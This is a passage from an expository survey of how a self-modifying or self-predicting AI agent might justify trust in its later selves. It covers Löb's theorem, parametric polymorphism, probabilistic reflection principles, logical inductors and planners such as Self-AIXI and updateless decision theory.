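D thus implies that D is consistent with a basic theory of arithmetic, so D must be false by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The second line fails with a weaker kind of trust, because T₀ could be right about simpler statements and still refute a true statement of the form "for every n there is a proof".

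Łełyk and Walsh asked whether sequences that no program can generate could be endless. The answer depends on how arithmetic describes the sequence. If a formula specifies each theory's axioms directly, endless sequences exist for the third row, and they are only slightly too complicated for a program to generate. If the formula instead picks out a program that lists each theory's axioms, the sequence has to be more complicated. An actual agent could use neither kind, because it has to compute which proofs to accept tomorrow.

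Their results also imply that no sequence of sound theories can have full trust if a formula of arithmetic picks out the programs and each theory can use that formula to identify the next. The formula has a fixed complexity, and full trust covers more complex statements, for which the argument about removing T₀ applies again. For certain statements about sets of numbers, Pakhomov and Walsh prove a stronger result that rules out every endless sequence, however complicated its description.

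All existing sequences are artificial, built from self-reference and conditions like C(n). The theories that mathematicians use for other purposes seem to be ordered by strength with no infinite descent. Designers who want an endless sequence therefore cannot expect to find a suitable theory among the familiar axioms for sets and numbers, and have to build an unusual one for the agent.

### Parametric polymorphism: safe for κ steps

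An agent can also use the same theory at every step if it makes a different claim about its actions. Fallenstein's method for this, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe in their 2013 paper, is called parametric polymorphism. It adds to PA a constant κ (the Greek letter kappa), which stands for some natural number, but no axiom gives its value. For every statement φ(κ), the resulting theory, Tκ, has the axiom

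if κ > 0, then □φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)

where □ stands for provability in Tκ itself. From the existence of a proof about κ, the agent may infer the same claim about κ − 1.

The agent takes an action only if it has proved in Tκ that the action is safe for κ steps. For an agent that runs a pump, "safe" could mean that the tank doesn't overflow during those steps. To approve keeping its own program, today's agent reasons as follows.

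1. Tomorrow's self will act only if Tκ proves that its action is safe for κ steps from then on.
2. If κ > 0, the axiom implies that tomorrow's action really is safe for κ − 1 steps.
3. Today's agent can check today's step directly. One safe step followed by κ − 1 safe steps makes κ safe steps.
4. If κ = 0, there are no steps to check.

So Tκ proves that carrying on is safe for κ steps, and the same proof will work tomorrow. The axiom lets the agent conclude slightly less than its later self proved, which is why Löb's theorem does not apply. The guarantee is one step shorter, but that is enough because one step will have passed by tomorrow.

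An induction on κ shows that the theory is consistent. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true, since their condition κ > 0 is false. Everything Tκ proves is therefore true when κ is 0. When κ is 1, the axioms require only that whatever Tκ proves is true when κ is 0, so they are true again, and so is everything Tκ proves. This makes the axioms true when κ is 2, and so on. The theory is therefore sound whichever number κ stands for. If the agent proves an action safe for κ steps, its designers, reasoning from outside the theory, can conclude that the action is safe for any number of steps, and so forever, although the agent itself cannot.

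In one respect Tκ goes further than Fallenstein's sound sequence, because it works even when no finite calculation can settle whether a step is safe. Suppose the agent publishes mathematical results and must never publish a false one. A claim such as "this program halts on every input" can be false without any finite calculation showing it. Tκ still lets the agent prove that it will publish nothing false in the next κ steps, as long as the claims stay within a fixed level of complexity for which the theory can define truth.

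The agent never learns the value of κ. It can't even prove that κ is greater than 0, because the axiom for 0 = 1 would then give it a proof that Tκ is consistent. Its designers can't tell it the value either. If they added the axiom κ = 7 and the agent used this stronger theory every day, tomorrow's proofs would show only what follows if κ is 7. Today's agent needs to know what follows if κ is 6, so it could no longer rely on those proofs.

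The unknown horizon also makes some sensible decisions hard to justify. Suppose a repair costs 100 dollars today and saves 1,000 dollars next month, and the agent compares total earnings over the next κ steps. The repair is worthwhile if κ reaches into next month, but κ might be 0, so the agent cannot prove that the repair is at least as good as doing nothing. It also cannot learn more about κ through observation. The same uncertainty keeps the agent out of the procrastination paradox. If its goal is for the button to be pressed within κ steps, it can't justify waiting, because there might be no steps left.

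### Model polymorphism in a theorem prover

In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar adapted this idea to higher-order logic (HOL), whose statements can range over functions and sets as well as numbers. They used HOL4, a proof assistant for this logic. HOL cannot prove its own soundness outright. But HOL4 can build a model of HOL, a structure in which everything HOL proves is true, if one assumes that a large cardinal exists. A large cardinal is an infinite size beyond those that the usual axioms provide. Fallenstein and Kumar then had to show that a statement φ means the same inside the model as outside it. In that case, if HOL proves φ, φ is true in the model and therefore holds.

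Assuming that one large cardinal exists justifies trust in HOL without that assumption, but trusting a later self that also needs the assumption requires a larger model. For endless trust, Fallenstein and Kumar use model polymorphism, which assumes an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and leaves the number of available levels as a variable. *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019) describes this as proving an action safe for an arbitrary number of steps, with the number hidden from the proof system.

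Kumar's team tried to apply model polymorphism to agents in Botworld, where they could check every detail. Kumar told Creighton that proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection in a HOL prover was a massive undertaking. The team built much of the software it needed and learned more about what a prototype agent would require. The method needs assumptions stronger than those of ordinary mathematics, and it takes a great deal of work to connect statements inside the model with those outside.

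### Theories that prove their own consistency

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies only to theories that contain enough arithmetic. From the 1990s onward, the logician Dan Willard built weaker theories that prove their own consistency. They treat subtraction and division as basic operations and can still express facts about products. But they do not prove that every pair of numbers has a product, so they cannot show that there are numbers large enough to code the usual self-referential argument.

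If a theory of this kind proves that every two numbers have a sum, it can prove its own consistency only for restricted proof methods, which don't let a proof use intermediate results freely. To cover ordinary proofs, it must also give up the general claim about sums. These theories can still prove translated versions of all PA's theorems of the form "for all x, a checkable property holds" if designers add them as axioms.

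Willard's theories avoid the restriction on consistency, but Willard showed that they can prove only an approximation to the full reflection schema. The step from consistency to truth that works for Fallenstein's sequence is also harder here. It requires the theory to show that a long calculation has a correspondingly long proof, and a theory that does not prove that products exist may be unable to show this. An agent using such a theory would also have trouble with everyday planning, since it could not assume that multiplying a probability by a utility always gives a result.

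The mathematician Nik Weaver took another approach in 2013, adding to PA a predicate A(φ), read "φ is assertible", which is meant to express that there are good grounds for asserting φ. The enlarged system can prove that everything it proves is assertible, which Weaver regards as a way of verifying its own soundness. Weaver uses this to resolve several paradoxes about rational agents that may act only under precisely stated conditions.

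Löb's theorem still limits how an agent can use assertibility. If the system also proved that every assertible statement is true, it would contain the reflection schema for itself and be inconsistent. Even the weaker principle that whatever is assertibly assertible is assertible, A(A(φ)) → A(φ), makes every statement assertible. If A(φ) is provable, then A(φ) is assertible, so φ is assertible by this principle. The system therefore proves □A(φ) → A(φ), and by Löb's theorem it proves A(φ) for every φ, including 0 = 1. So an agent that relies on assertibility either adds another layer of it each time it relies on a later self, or ends up treating every statement as assertible.

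A theory can also prove its own soundness if it describes itself in an unusual way. In *A classification of incompleteness statements*, Towsner and Walsh (2025) work out when this is possible for theories about numbers and sets of numbers. They consider eight combinations of how sound the theory is, how complex its definition is and what kind of soundness is to be proved. Some sufficiently strong theory can prove its own soundness in six of these combinations, but none can in the other two.

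The simplest trick starts with a sound theory U and defines T by the rule "φ is an axiom of T if φ is an axiom of U and U is sound". Since U is sound, T has the same axioms as U. T can prove its own soundness by considering two cases. If U is sound, T is the same theory as U, so T is sound. If U is not sound, T has no axioms and proves only logical truths, so T is still sound.

This doesn't let an agent trust its proof checker. The checker compares each line of a proof with the axioms of U, so the agent needs to know that U is sound. To infer this from the soundness of T, it would have to prove that T and U have the same axioms, which it can't do without first proving U sound. Towsner and Walsh show a worse mismatch in some of the other cases, where the theory proves that one of its own theorems is not among its axioms, although adding that theorem as an axiom would not change what the theory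 proves.

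## Can an agent that reasons with probabilities trust its later beliefs?

An agent that holds its beliefs to different degrees does not have to prove that tomorrow's conclusions will be true. It can treat them as evidence, as people treat a good weather forecast. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen turned this idea into a principle in 1984 and defended it again in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995):

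P(A | P′(A) = r) = r

Under the principle philosophers call Reflection, an agent that learned today that it will give A a probability of 70 per cent tomorrow would give A 70 per cent at once. This principle is weaker than the reflection schema, which lets an agent infer φ from "φ is provable", because it only lets the agent infer "A is 70 per cent likely" from "tomorrow I will find A 70 per cent likely".

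Usually the agent does not know what it will think tomorrow. Suppose it will inspect a pump tonight, and A is "the pump is safe". The inspection has a 60 per cent chance of going well, and the agent expects to give A 90 per cent if it does and 20 per cent if it goes badly. By Reflection, its probability for A today must be the weighted average, 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. A probability of 95 per cent today would be higher than either probability it might give tomorrow. Van Fraassen compares this to a weather forecaster who announces at 6 pm that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, although the forecaster's own procedures will put it below 20 per cent by 8 am, whatever data arrive overnight.

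Reflection would let the agent leave the registers open. Suppose that tomorrow the agent will write two numbers only if it is then at least 99 per cent sure they are correct. By Reflection, it is at least 99 per cent sure today that any numbers it writes tomorrow will be correct. For the agent today, the chance of a wrong entry is therefore at most 1 in 100, below the 1 in 51 at which leaving the registers open stops being worthwhile.

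### Drugs, forgetting and other reasons for distrust

Not every agent should obey Reflection. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects six kinds of counterexample. In one, due to David Christensen, a drug makes people 99 per cent sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone about to take it knows that they will believe this, but has no reason to believe it now. In another, due to William Talbott, a person eating spaghetti expects to forget the meal and later remember only that they have spaghetti at one dinner in ten. Reflection would require them to be only 10 per cent sure now that they are eating spaghetti. According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, most philosophers find the principle implausible, and such cases are compelling evidence against it.

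Van Fraassen replies that if a drug has taken over someone's mind, what they say no longer expresses their opinion, so Reflection does not apply, just as it does not apply to a time when they will be dead. If they are still in control, they can resolve to change their mind only for good reasons. He suggests that people who forget what they ate on a given day should have no definite opinion about whether they ate a particular meal that day, rather than giving it a low probability.

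This defence keeps the principle by narrowing what counts as an opinion, which is little help to the designer of a machine. If a faulty memory chip makes the machine 99 per cent sure that the pump is safe, the machine will start the pump whether or not that probability counts as its opinion.

Briggs instead shows that Reflection follows from probability theory if the agent is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and that whatever it takes as evidence will be true. The result also assumes that the agent knows its own present probabilities and that exactly one of the possible bodies of evidence will turn up. If some evidence would bring the agent's probability for A to 70 per cent tomorrow, then its probability today for A given that evidence is already 70 per cent. Averaging over all such evidence still gives 70 per cent.

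When the agent is less sure of its later self, Briggs subtracts the expected error, D:

P(A | P′(A) = r) = r − D

In an example from Patrick Maher, a magician called Persi is about to report the result of a coin toss. You are 90 per cent sure that he knows the result, and you know that he will make you certain of whatever he reports. If he reports heads, there is a 90 per cent chance that he knows and a 5 per cent chance that he has guessed correctly. Today, you should therefore be only 95 per cent confident that the coin landed heads if you later become certain that it did, so D is 0.05. If an agent expects its errors in both directions to cancel out, D is zero and the agent obeys Reflection even though it expects to make mistakes.

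There is also an argument that anyone who violates Reflection can be made to lose money for certain. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that tomorrow it will give A 80 per cent or some other figure, but if it learned today that the figure will be 80, it would give A only 60 per cent. A bookmaker pays the agent 60 cents for a ticket that pays 1 dollar if A is true, and they agree to cancel the sale if tomorrow's figure is not 80. If it is 80, the agent will be willing to buy the ticket back for 80 cents, losing 20 cents. The agent also bets the bookmaker 10 cents at even odds that the figure will be 80, so it loses 10 cents in either case.

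Briggs answers that this loss reveals self-doubt rather than inconsistency. An agent may have good evidence that its later self will be unreliable, and it is then right to disagree with that later self. Someone about to take Christensen's drug would be sensible to arrange to avoid bookmakers tomorrow rather than start believing today that they can fly.

Forgetting also raises the opposite question of when a later self should trust an earlier one. *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn 2023) adds a backward-looking principle for forgetting and other changes for the worse. The spaghetti eater illustrates why one might want it. If they later find a diary entry recording that they were sure of the meal, they have good reason to prefer that certainty to their present 10 per cent.

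### Learning by thinking

These conditions cover what the agent will observe, but by tomorrow it will also have had another day to think. Ordinary probability theory can't model the effect of that thinking, because it too assumes logical omniscience. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction* that if one statement implies another, the theory requires the second to be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That is a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

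A real agent needs probabilities for mathematical statements that it has not yet settled. Because its program is a mathematical object, some of these statements will be about its own probabilities, and self-reference becomes a problem again.

### "My probability for this sentence is below 30 per cent"

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász designed a logic that assigns probabilities to statements about those same probabilities. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents it as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem about defining truth. Their principle is that for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

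if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The agent is thus certain of its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, but it need not know them exactly. To see why exact knowledge is impossible, take a sentence G that is equivalent to "P(G) is below 0.3". The diagonal lemma supplies one. There are three cases:

- **P(G) is below 0.3.** The agent is certain of this, and this is what G states. It is therefore certain of G, and P(G) is 1.
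- **P(G) is above 0.3.** The agent is certain of this too, so it is certain that G is false, and P(G) is 0.
- **P(G) is exactly 0.3.** The agent is certain that P(G) lies between 0.299 and 0.301, and within any narrower range around 0.3, but not whether it is below 0.3. It can give "slightly below" 30 per cent and "0.3 or slightly above" 70 per cent. It then gives G 30 per cent, as assumed.

Only the last case is consistent, and it would also fail if the agent knew that P(G) was exactly 0.3. The agent would then see that 0.3 is not below 0.3, conclude that G is false and lower P(G) to 0.

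*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* also shows that one assignment of probabilities can satisfy the principle for all sentences at once. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, as a comment on the paper explains. For G alone, the idea can be shown on a graph with the agent's current probability for G along the bottom and the probability it ought to have in response up the side. The line stays at 1 until 0.3 and then drops to 0. If the agent may respond with any probability between 0 and 1 when its current probability is exactly 0.3, the drop becomes a vertical line, which must cross the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal.

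The proof shows that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists but does not give a program that computes it. The post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* says that nobody had yet worked out whether the logic solves the Löbian obstacle. Researchers later found that the procrastination paradox arises in this logic.

### Löb's theorem without certainty

Stuart Armstrong showed in 2013 that Löb's theorem fails for a logic of this kind. Under a probabilistic version of the theorem, a system that proves "if P(φ) ≥ 0.9, then φ" would also prove φ. The usual proof fails at iteration, the step from "φ is provable" to "it is provable that φ is provable". If the agent assigns a sentence a probability of at least 95 per cent, it can be certain only that it assigns the sentence more than, say, 94.9 per cent.

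That small loss is enough to block Löb's proof. The sentence L in the proof now amounts to "if P(L) ≥ 0.95, then φ", but the proof only gets as far as "if P(L) ≥ 0.951, then φ". This is slightly weaker than L, so L does not follow. The difference between the two thresholds can be as small as one likes, as long as it is not zero.

Armstrong also gave a counterexample, which rules out any other proof. Let φ be 0 = 1. The system proves that 0 = 1 is false, so it can prove that P(0 = 1) is below 1 per cent, provided it knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. The conditional "if P(0 = 1) ≥ 0.9, then 0 = 1" is then true simply because its first half is false. The system proves the conditional without proving 0 = 1. (It can prove that P(0 = 1) is below any particular positive number, but not the single statement covering all positive numbers, which would tell it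 that the probability is exactly 0.)

In a theory such as PA, the corresponding conditional, "if the theory proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", expresses the theory's consistency, which the theory cannot prove. Armstrong's system can know something similar about itself, that it does not strongly believe a contradiction. This removes the argument that probabilistic agents cannot trust themselves. It does not show that they do trust themselves about the sentences that matter to a plan, because the counterexample works only for a sentence the system has already refuted.

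An agent that reasons with probabilities needs something like Reflection, which would let it treat its later 95 per cent confidence that a pump is safe as a reason to be 95 per cent sure now. It should not want to prove "if I give 'the pump is safe' at least 95 per cent, then the pump is safe", because even a well-calibrated agent is wrong about one in twenty of the claims to which it gives 95 per cent.

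FairBot's cooperation with its own copy depends on Löb's theorem, so probabilistic agents, which lose the theorem, also seemed to lose this way of cooperating. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* offers a replacement based on a related result that is easier to prove than Löb's theorem. It proves a probabilistic version of that result but does not yet confirm that the assumptions are reasonable.

### Do agents need such a logic?

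One critic, who had worked on software verification, thought MIRI had oversold Christiano's result. People predict their own behaviour quite well without any special logic, and the critic had seen no argument that AI systems would be different. Verification researchers also routinely prove facts about programs, although no general method can decide such facts for every program. An agent could make only changes that are easy to check, for example by dividing the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and following the transitions between them.

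Christiano agreed that MIRI had overstated the importance of the result, but replied that there was still no formal account of the thought "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". People evidently reason this way, which suggests that such an account exists and that we don't yet fully understand it. Another participant questioned whether the obstacle mattered, since an AI could extrapolate its own behaviour by rough Bayesian methods and never meet it.

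A defender of the research answered that people often fail to predict themselves, even about ordinary changes of mood. The defender imagined an emulated human brain making billions of small changes to itself to become far more intelligent, and doubted that ordinary human judgement could make each change safe enough. This is Yudkowsky's point that small risks add up over many rewrites. The defender also argued that checking a program's loops and variables would not be enough, because the first version cannot examine in detail a millionth version built on principles it does not understand.

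The critic's case is stronger for an agent that keeps its present program, because such an agent makes no risky redesigns and its record so far is good evidence of how well it reasons. This supports trusting experience, but it leaves open Christiano's question of how an agent's trust in its later thinking can be both learned from experience and free of paradox.

### A market in mathematical statements

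Three years later, Garrabrant and colleagues gave an answer for beliefs. Their reasoner, a logical inductor, assigns a probability Pₙ(φ) to each sentence φ on each day n. They treat this probability as the price of a share that pays 1 dollar if φ is true and nothing otherwise. A slow theorem prover publishes new theorems from day to day, and traders look for mistakes in the prices. A trader might notice that φ and "not φ" together cost only 80 cents, and buy both without knowing whether φ is true.

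The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a strategy computable in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The paper also gives an algorithm that meets this condition. Each day, the algorithm combines a growing number of traders into one, keeping each within a budget. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true, so the combined trader's total gain never exceeds 1 dollar.

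Such prices exist because each trader has to change its orders gradually as prices change. If traders could buy G at any price below 30 cents and sell it at 30 cents or more, no price would be stable. For a series of sentences that each amount to "my probability on day n is below 30 per cent", the prices approach 30 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell whether a given day's price will be above or below 30 cents.

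A logical inductor also learns to expect no predictable change of mind. Its price for a sentence today approaches the average of the prices it expects on a later day. The self-trust theorem goes further. Take a series of sentences φₙ and thresholds pₙ, and let f(n) be some day after day n. Then

Eₙ(φₙ · Iₙ) ≳ pₙ · Eₙ(Iₙ)

where Eₙ is the reasoner's expected value on day n, and φₙ counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if not. Iₙ measures whether the reasoner's probability for φₙ on day f(n) will exceed pₙ. It is 0 up to pₙ, rises steadily just above it, and is 1 from there on. The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows".

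Dividing both sides by Eₙ(Iₙ) gives, roughly,

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.

Even if the reasoner now thinks φ is unlikely, it gives φ a probability of at least 95 per cent on the assumption that it will later give φ more than 95 per cent. This is close to van Fraassen's principle, but it covers what the reasoner learns by thinking.

The threshold must be gradual. Let φ be "my later probability for φ is below 50 per cent". If that later probability is 50 per cent or more, φ is false. A reasoner that trusted its later self at a sharp threshold would have to give φ at least 50 per cent in that case, even though φ is certainly false. Garrabrant and colleagues' reasoner gives φ a very low probability if it supposes that the later probability will be exactly 50 per cent, but roughly 50 per cent if it supposes that the later probability will be extremely close to 50 per cent. It can therefore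 recognise that its later self will be wrong about a paradox and still trust it on other matters.

Löb's theorem does not block this kind of self-trust, because the reasoner never accepts "if I come to believe φ, then φ is true". Learning that it will later give φ a probability of 95 per cent supports giving φ about 95 per cent today, but does not prove φ. The reasoner also does not need a weaker theory each day, so the same program can go on trusting itself indefinitely.

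A logical inductor learns to trust its axioms in a similar way. If it uses PA, it becomes almost certain by day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols, for any computable function f, however fast it grows. A proof-based agent would need a very long proof to establish this. The inductor relies on the pattern of past failures to find a contradiction, and it can come to trust ZFC in the same way. It also learns to distrust inconsistent theories long before anyone could find the contradictions in them. But its probability for the general statement "PA is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because PA can neither prove nor refute the statement.

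### What the theorem leaves out

In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant and colleagues describe logical inductors as placing "strong trust in their own reasoning process". This trust covers a very wide range of sentences, but there is no guarantee of when it begins to hold. A logical inductor remains one if its probabilities are changed on any finite number of days, so it could assign nonsensical probabilities for its first million days and still satisfy the self-trust theorem.

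There is also no general rule for how long the agent must wait. Suppose a program could compute, for every theorem and every level below 1 dollar, such as 99 cents, a day after which the theorem's price stays above that level. To find out whether φ is provable, one could then search for a proof of φ and, at the same time, for a day when φ's price is too low for a theorem on that day. One of the searches would succeed, because φ's price settles below 1 dollar if φ has no proof. The program could therefore be used to decide which sentences are provable, and no program can do that.

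The theorem also applies to a series of sentences and gives no assurance about any particular one. An agent that has to decide once, today, whether to trust tomorrow's verdict on one pump cannot rely on what happens as n grows. The error term matters most for verdicts the agent thinks it is unlikely to reach. If the agent sees only a one-in-a-million chance that it will come to believe φ, both sides of the inequality are at most about a millionth, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing until the error is much smaller than that.

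Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend the algorithm for practical use, and they call its running time "abysmal". It also cannot focus its computation on a question that matters for a decision, such as whether a pump setting is safe. Above all, it forms beliefs but takes no actions. Even if an agent can rely on tomorrow's probability that the pump is safe, it still has to ask whether its future self will use that probability to choose well.

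## Can a planner that maximises expected utility rely on its later choices?

An agent that maximises expected utility needs no proof before it acts. It works out the expected utility of each available action and takes the one with the highest. But the value of an action usually depends on what the agent does afterwards, so the calculation has to include its later choices. The agent can either decide on those choices now or predict them.

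### Deciding now or predicting

A planner such as AIXI chooses all its later actions along with its current one. It trusts itself to carry them out and never examines that trust.

A planner that predicts chooses only its next action, and treats everything it will do after that as one more uncertain fact about the world. The value of action a after history h is

Q(h, a) = E[γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + … | h, a]

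where r₁, r₂ and so on are the coming rewards and γ₁, γ₂ and so on are their discount weights. Unlike AIXI's formula, this one takes no maximum at later steps. The expectation covers the agent's later actions as well as its later observations. Catt and colleagues built an agent of this kind in 2023, called Self-AIXI, which has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people plan in much the same way, since they make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

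The agent can predict itself well only if its hypotheses include its own policy. AIXI's hypotheses cannot include its policy, because they are all computable and AIXI is not. Giving the agent a reflective oracle removes this difficulty.

The two methods agree if the agent correctly predicts what it will do in every possible situation. It then takes the best action at each step given what it will really do next, so it can't gain by changing any single choice. With discounted rewards, this is enough to make the whole policy optimal.

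### Sink or swim

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) illustrates the possible effect of such doubts with an example suggested by a researcher who writes as Diffractor. An agent on an island wants to reach another island, but would much rather stay where it is than drown. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink.

Suppose that staying is worth 0, reaching the other island is worth 10 and drowning is worth −990. A planner that decides its later choices now can choose to jump in and then swim, so it values jumping at 10 and jumps. A planner that predicts its later choices must estimate how likely it is to swim. If it estimates a 0.5 per cent chance of sinking, jumping is worth 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 990 = 5, and it jumps. At 2 per cent, jumping is worth 9.8 − 19.8 = −10, and it stays ashore. The two options are equal at 1 per cent.

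The doubt is mistaken, because once in the water the agent would compare 10 with −990 and swim. But the agent never gets into the water, so it never learns that it would swim.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) defines planners that combine the two methods. A k-step planner decides its next k actions now and predicts the rest. Suppose the crossing takes ten strokes, and the agent sees a 0.2 per cent chance of giving up at each one. A one-step planner decides only on the jump and estimates its chance of getting across at about 98 per cent, which is too low for it to jump. A six-step planner decides on the jump and the first five strokes, so it has to predict only the last five. Its estimate is just over 99 per cent, which is high enough for it to jump.

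Experience does not reliably remove the doubt. Meulemans and colleagues show that if an agent's hypotheses include the true combination of itself and its environment, its predictions of both become accurate over time. But this covers only the history that actually unfolds. An agent that stays ashore every day learns to predict that it will stay ashore, but it learns nothing about what it would do in the water, so it can go on believing forever that any departure from its habits would end in disaster.

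The original proof that Self-AIXI comes to behave like AIXI avoids this problem with a technical assumption called "reasonable off-policy". Wyeth objects that this assumption essentially assumes the conclusion. In the swimmer example, it amounts to assuming that the swimmer knows it would swim if it jumped, although it has never jumped.

### A theorem with a broken proof

Wyeth proposed a more transparent condition. Let π be the policy of a one-step planner and ψ its true environment, which must be deterministic. Write ψ^π for the probabilities of the histories that π produces in ψ, and ξ for the agent's own beliefs about what will happen, including what it will do. The theorem states that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that if

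ξ ≥ (1 − δ) · ψ^π

then π comes within ε of the best possible value. In other words, an agent that is nearly certain it will go on choosing as it does now, in the environment it is actually in, behaves almost optimally. If there is also only one best action at every step and the discounting is geometric, the agent stays near-optimal forever.

The post now includes a note from Wyeth saying that the theorem is broken. The proof repeatedly replaces the action the agent will take with the best action available. This is valid only if the agent can recognise the best action, but the agent may underestimate the value of actions it never takes. Wyeth thinks a special kind of reflective oracle might repair the result, but doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

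The swimmer shows how the condition can hold while the conclusion fails. Suppose the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that it will stay ashore, and it does stay. Of the remaining 0.1 per cent, it assigns nine tenths to jumping and sinking and one tenth to jumping and swimming. To value jumping, the agent has to suppose that it jumps, which rules out staying ashore and leaves a 90 per cent chance of sinking. Jumping is then worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 990 = −890, so the agent stays ashore, as it predicted. Raising the 99.9 per cent arbitrarily close to 100 would not change the result.

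So the agent has to know both what it will do and what it would do in situations that its own policy avoids.

### When today's action is evidence about tomorrow's

In this calculation, the agent treats its own action as evidence about itself. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory, in contrast to causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about. Meulemans and colleagues build it into their agents, which have hypotheses about whole universes, each containing both the agent and its environment. Such an agent values an action as

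Q(h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) · Q_λ(h, a)

where the sum runs over all universes λ, and w(λ | h, a) is the probability of λ once the agent has taken action a. Choosing an action therefore shifts the weights towards universes in which the agent acts that way.

Treating its own action as evidence about itself can also increase an agent's self-trust. Suppose a repair takes ten daily visits. The first visit has a utility of −20, the others 0, and the finished repair 30. The agent thinks it is equally likely to be the kind of machine that makes every visit or the kind that makes none. If the first visit did not count as evidence of which kind it is, starting would have an expected utility of ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5, and the agent would not start. But making the first visit rules out the kind that makes none, so the agent can expect to finish, and starting has an expected utility of 10.

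Meulemans and colleagues focus mainly on what this reasoning implies about other agents. An agent that knows it is playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy can treat its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

### Learning to trust by trying things

The swimmer would learn the truth if it sometimes jumped without meaning to. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) add random exploration to agents of this kind. Their main design, AIQI, predicts the total reward that will follow each action, including the effects of its own later choices. It does this without modelling its environment or planning. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except in a small fixed share of cases, when it picks an action at random.

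Kim and Lee prove that AIQI, with suitable parameters, eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible value if its hypotheses include the truth about its own returns. The same technique gives a version of this result for Self-AIXI without the off-policy assumption.

Exploration makes jumping less valuable in a case like the swimmer's. Suppose the agent faces the same choice every day and acts at random 1 per cent of the time. With two options at each decision, it will jump by accident about once in 200 days. Once in the water, it will also have a 0.5 per cent chance of choosing to sink, which reduces the actual value of jumping to 5. If it explored more than 2 per cent of the time, staying ashore would be the better choice.

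The guarantee also offers little protection against accidents along the way, because it compares the agent's prospects with the best that any policy could achieve from its present situation. An agent that has already drowned meets this standard, since no policy could improve its prospects.

### Why a planner might keep its doubts

The simplest way to remove the swimmer's doubt is to have the agent decide on all its actions in advance. Wyeth rejects this because an agent's later actions are sometimes out of its control. Samuel Alexander suggested the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. A planner like AIXI would keep going back into such a room, each time planning to behave properly, because it plans its later actions instead of predicting them.

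Suppose that cleaning the room is worth 10, and the robot has malfunctioned there on 30 per cent of its visits, doing damage valued at −100 each time. A planner that decides its later actions now still values another visit at 10. A planner that predicts its later actions from this record values the visit at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23, so it stays out. The same kind of doubt that keeps the swimmer ashore protects the robot, and Wyeth suspects that designers cannot have the protection without some of the drawback.

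Faults can even provide the exploration that the swimmer lacked. Wyeth argues that if every action always has at least some fixed chance of happening by mistake, and the agent's hypotheses include the truth, then the agent's estimates become accurate for all actions and its choices become near-optimal.

A one-step planner handles some faults badly. If a fault always swaps two actions, an agent that wants the first will select the first and get the second. An earlier design by Wyeth and Marcus Hutter deals with this by inferring at each step which actions the agent actually took. Wyeth still finds the one-step planner's choice reasonable, because a decision theory should specify which action the agent wants when it has control.

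Designers could also start the agent with a high prior probability that it will keep choosing by the same method. Unlike a reflection schema added as an axiom, this trust causes no contradiction, and the agent can lose that trust if it sees its actions going wrong. Wyeth nevertheless calls it clumsy to adjust prior probabilities this way.

### Would the agent rather change its later self?

Demski and colleagues say that an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance. Their agent has a policy that assigns an action to each observation, and observations include the agent's memory. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they set how the policy will respond to certain observations. Each of these has a lookalike that changes nothing, as when a robot pretends to use a soldering iron on its own circuits.

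An ordinary maximiser of expected utility can have reason to modify its later self even if that self will reason perfectly. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = 45 dollars. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent 10 dollars, so the ordinary maximiser refuses. It would therefore gain, in expectation, by modifying itself before the toss so that it pays.

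Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this conflict. The agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything, so it pays. Dai's two versions correspond to the two ways of planning. UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, while UDT 1.0 chooses only its response to the current observation and remains uncertain about its other responses.

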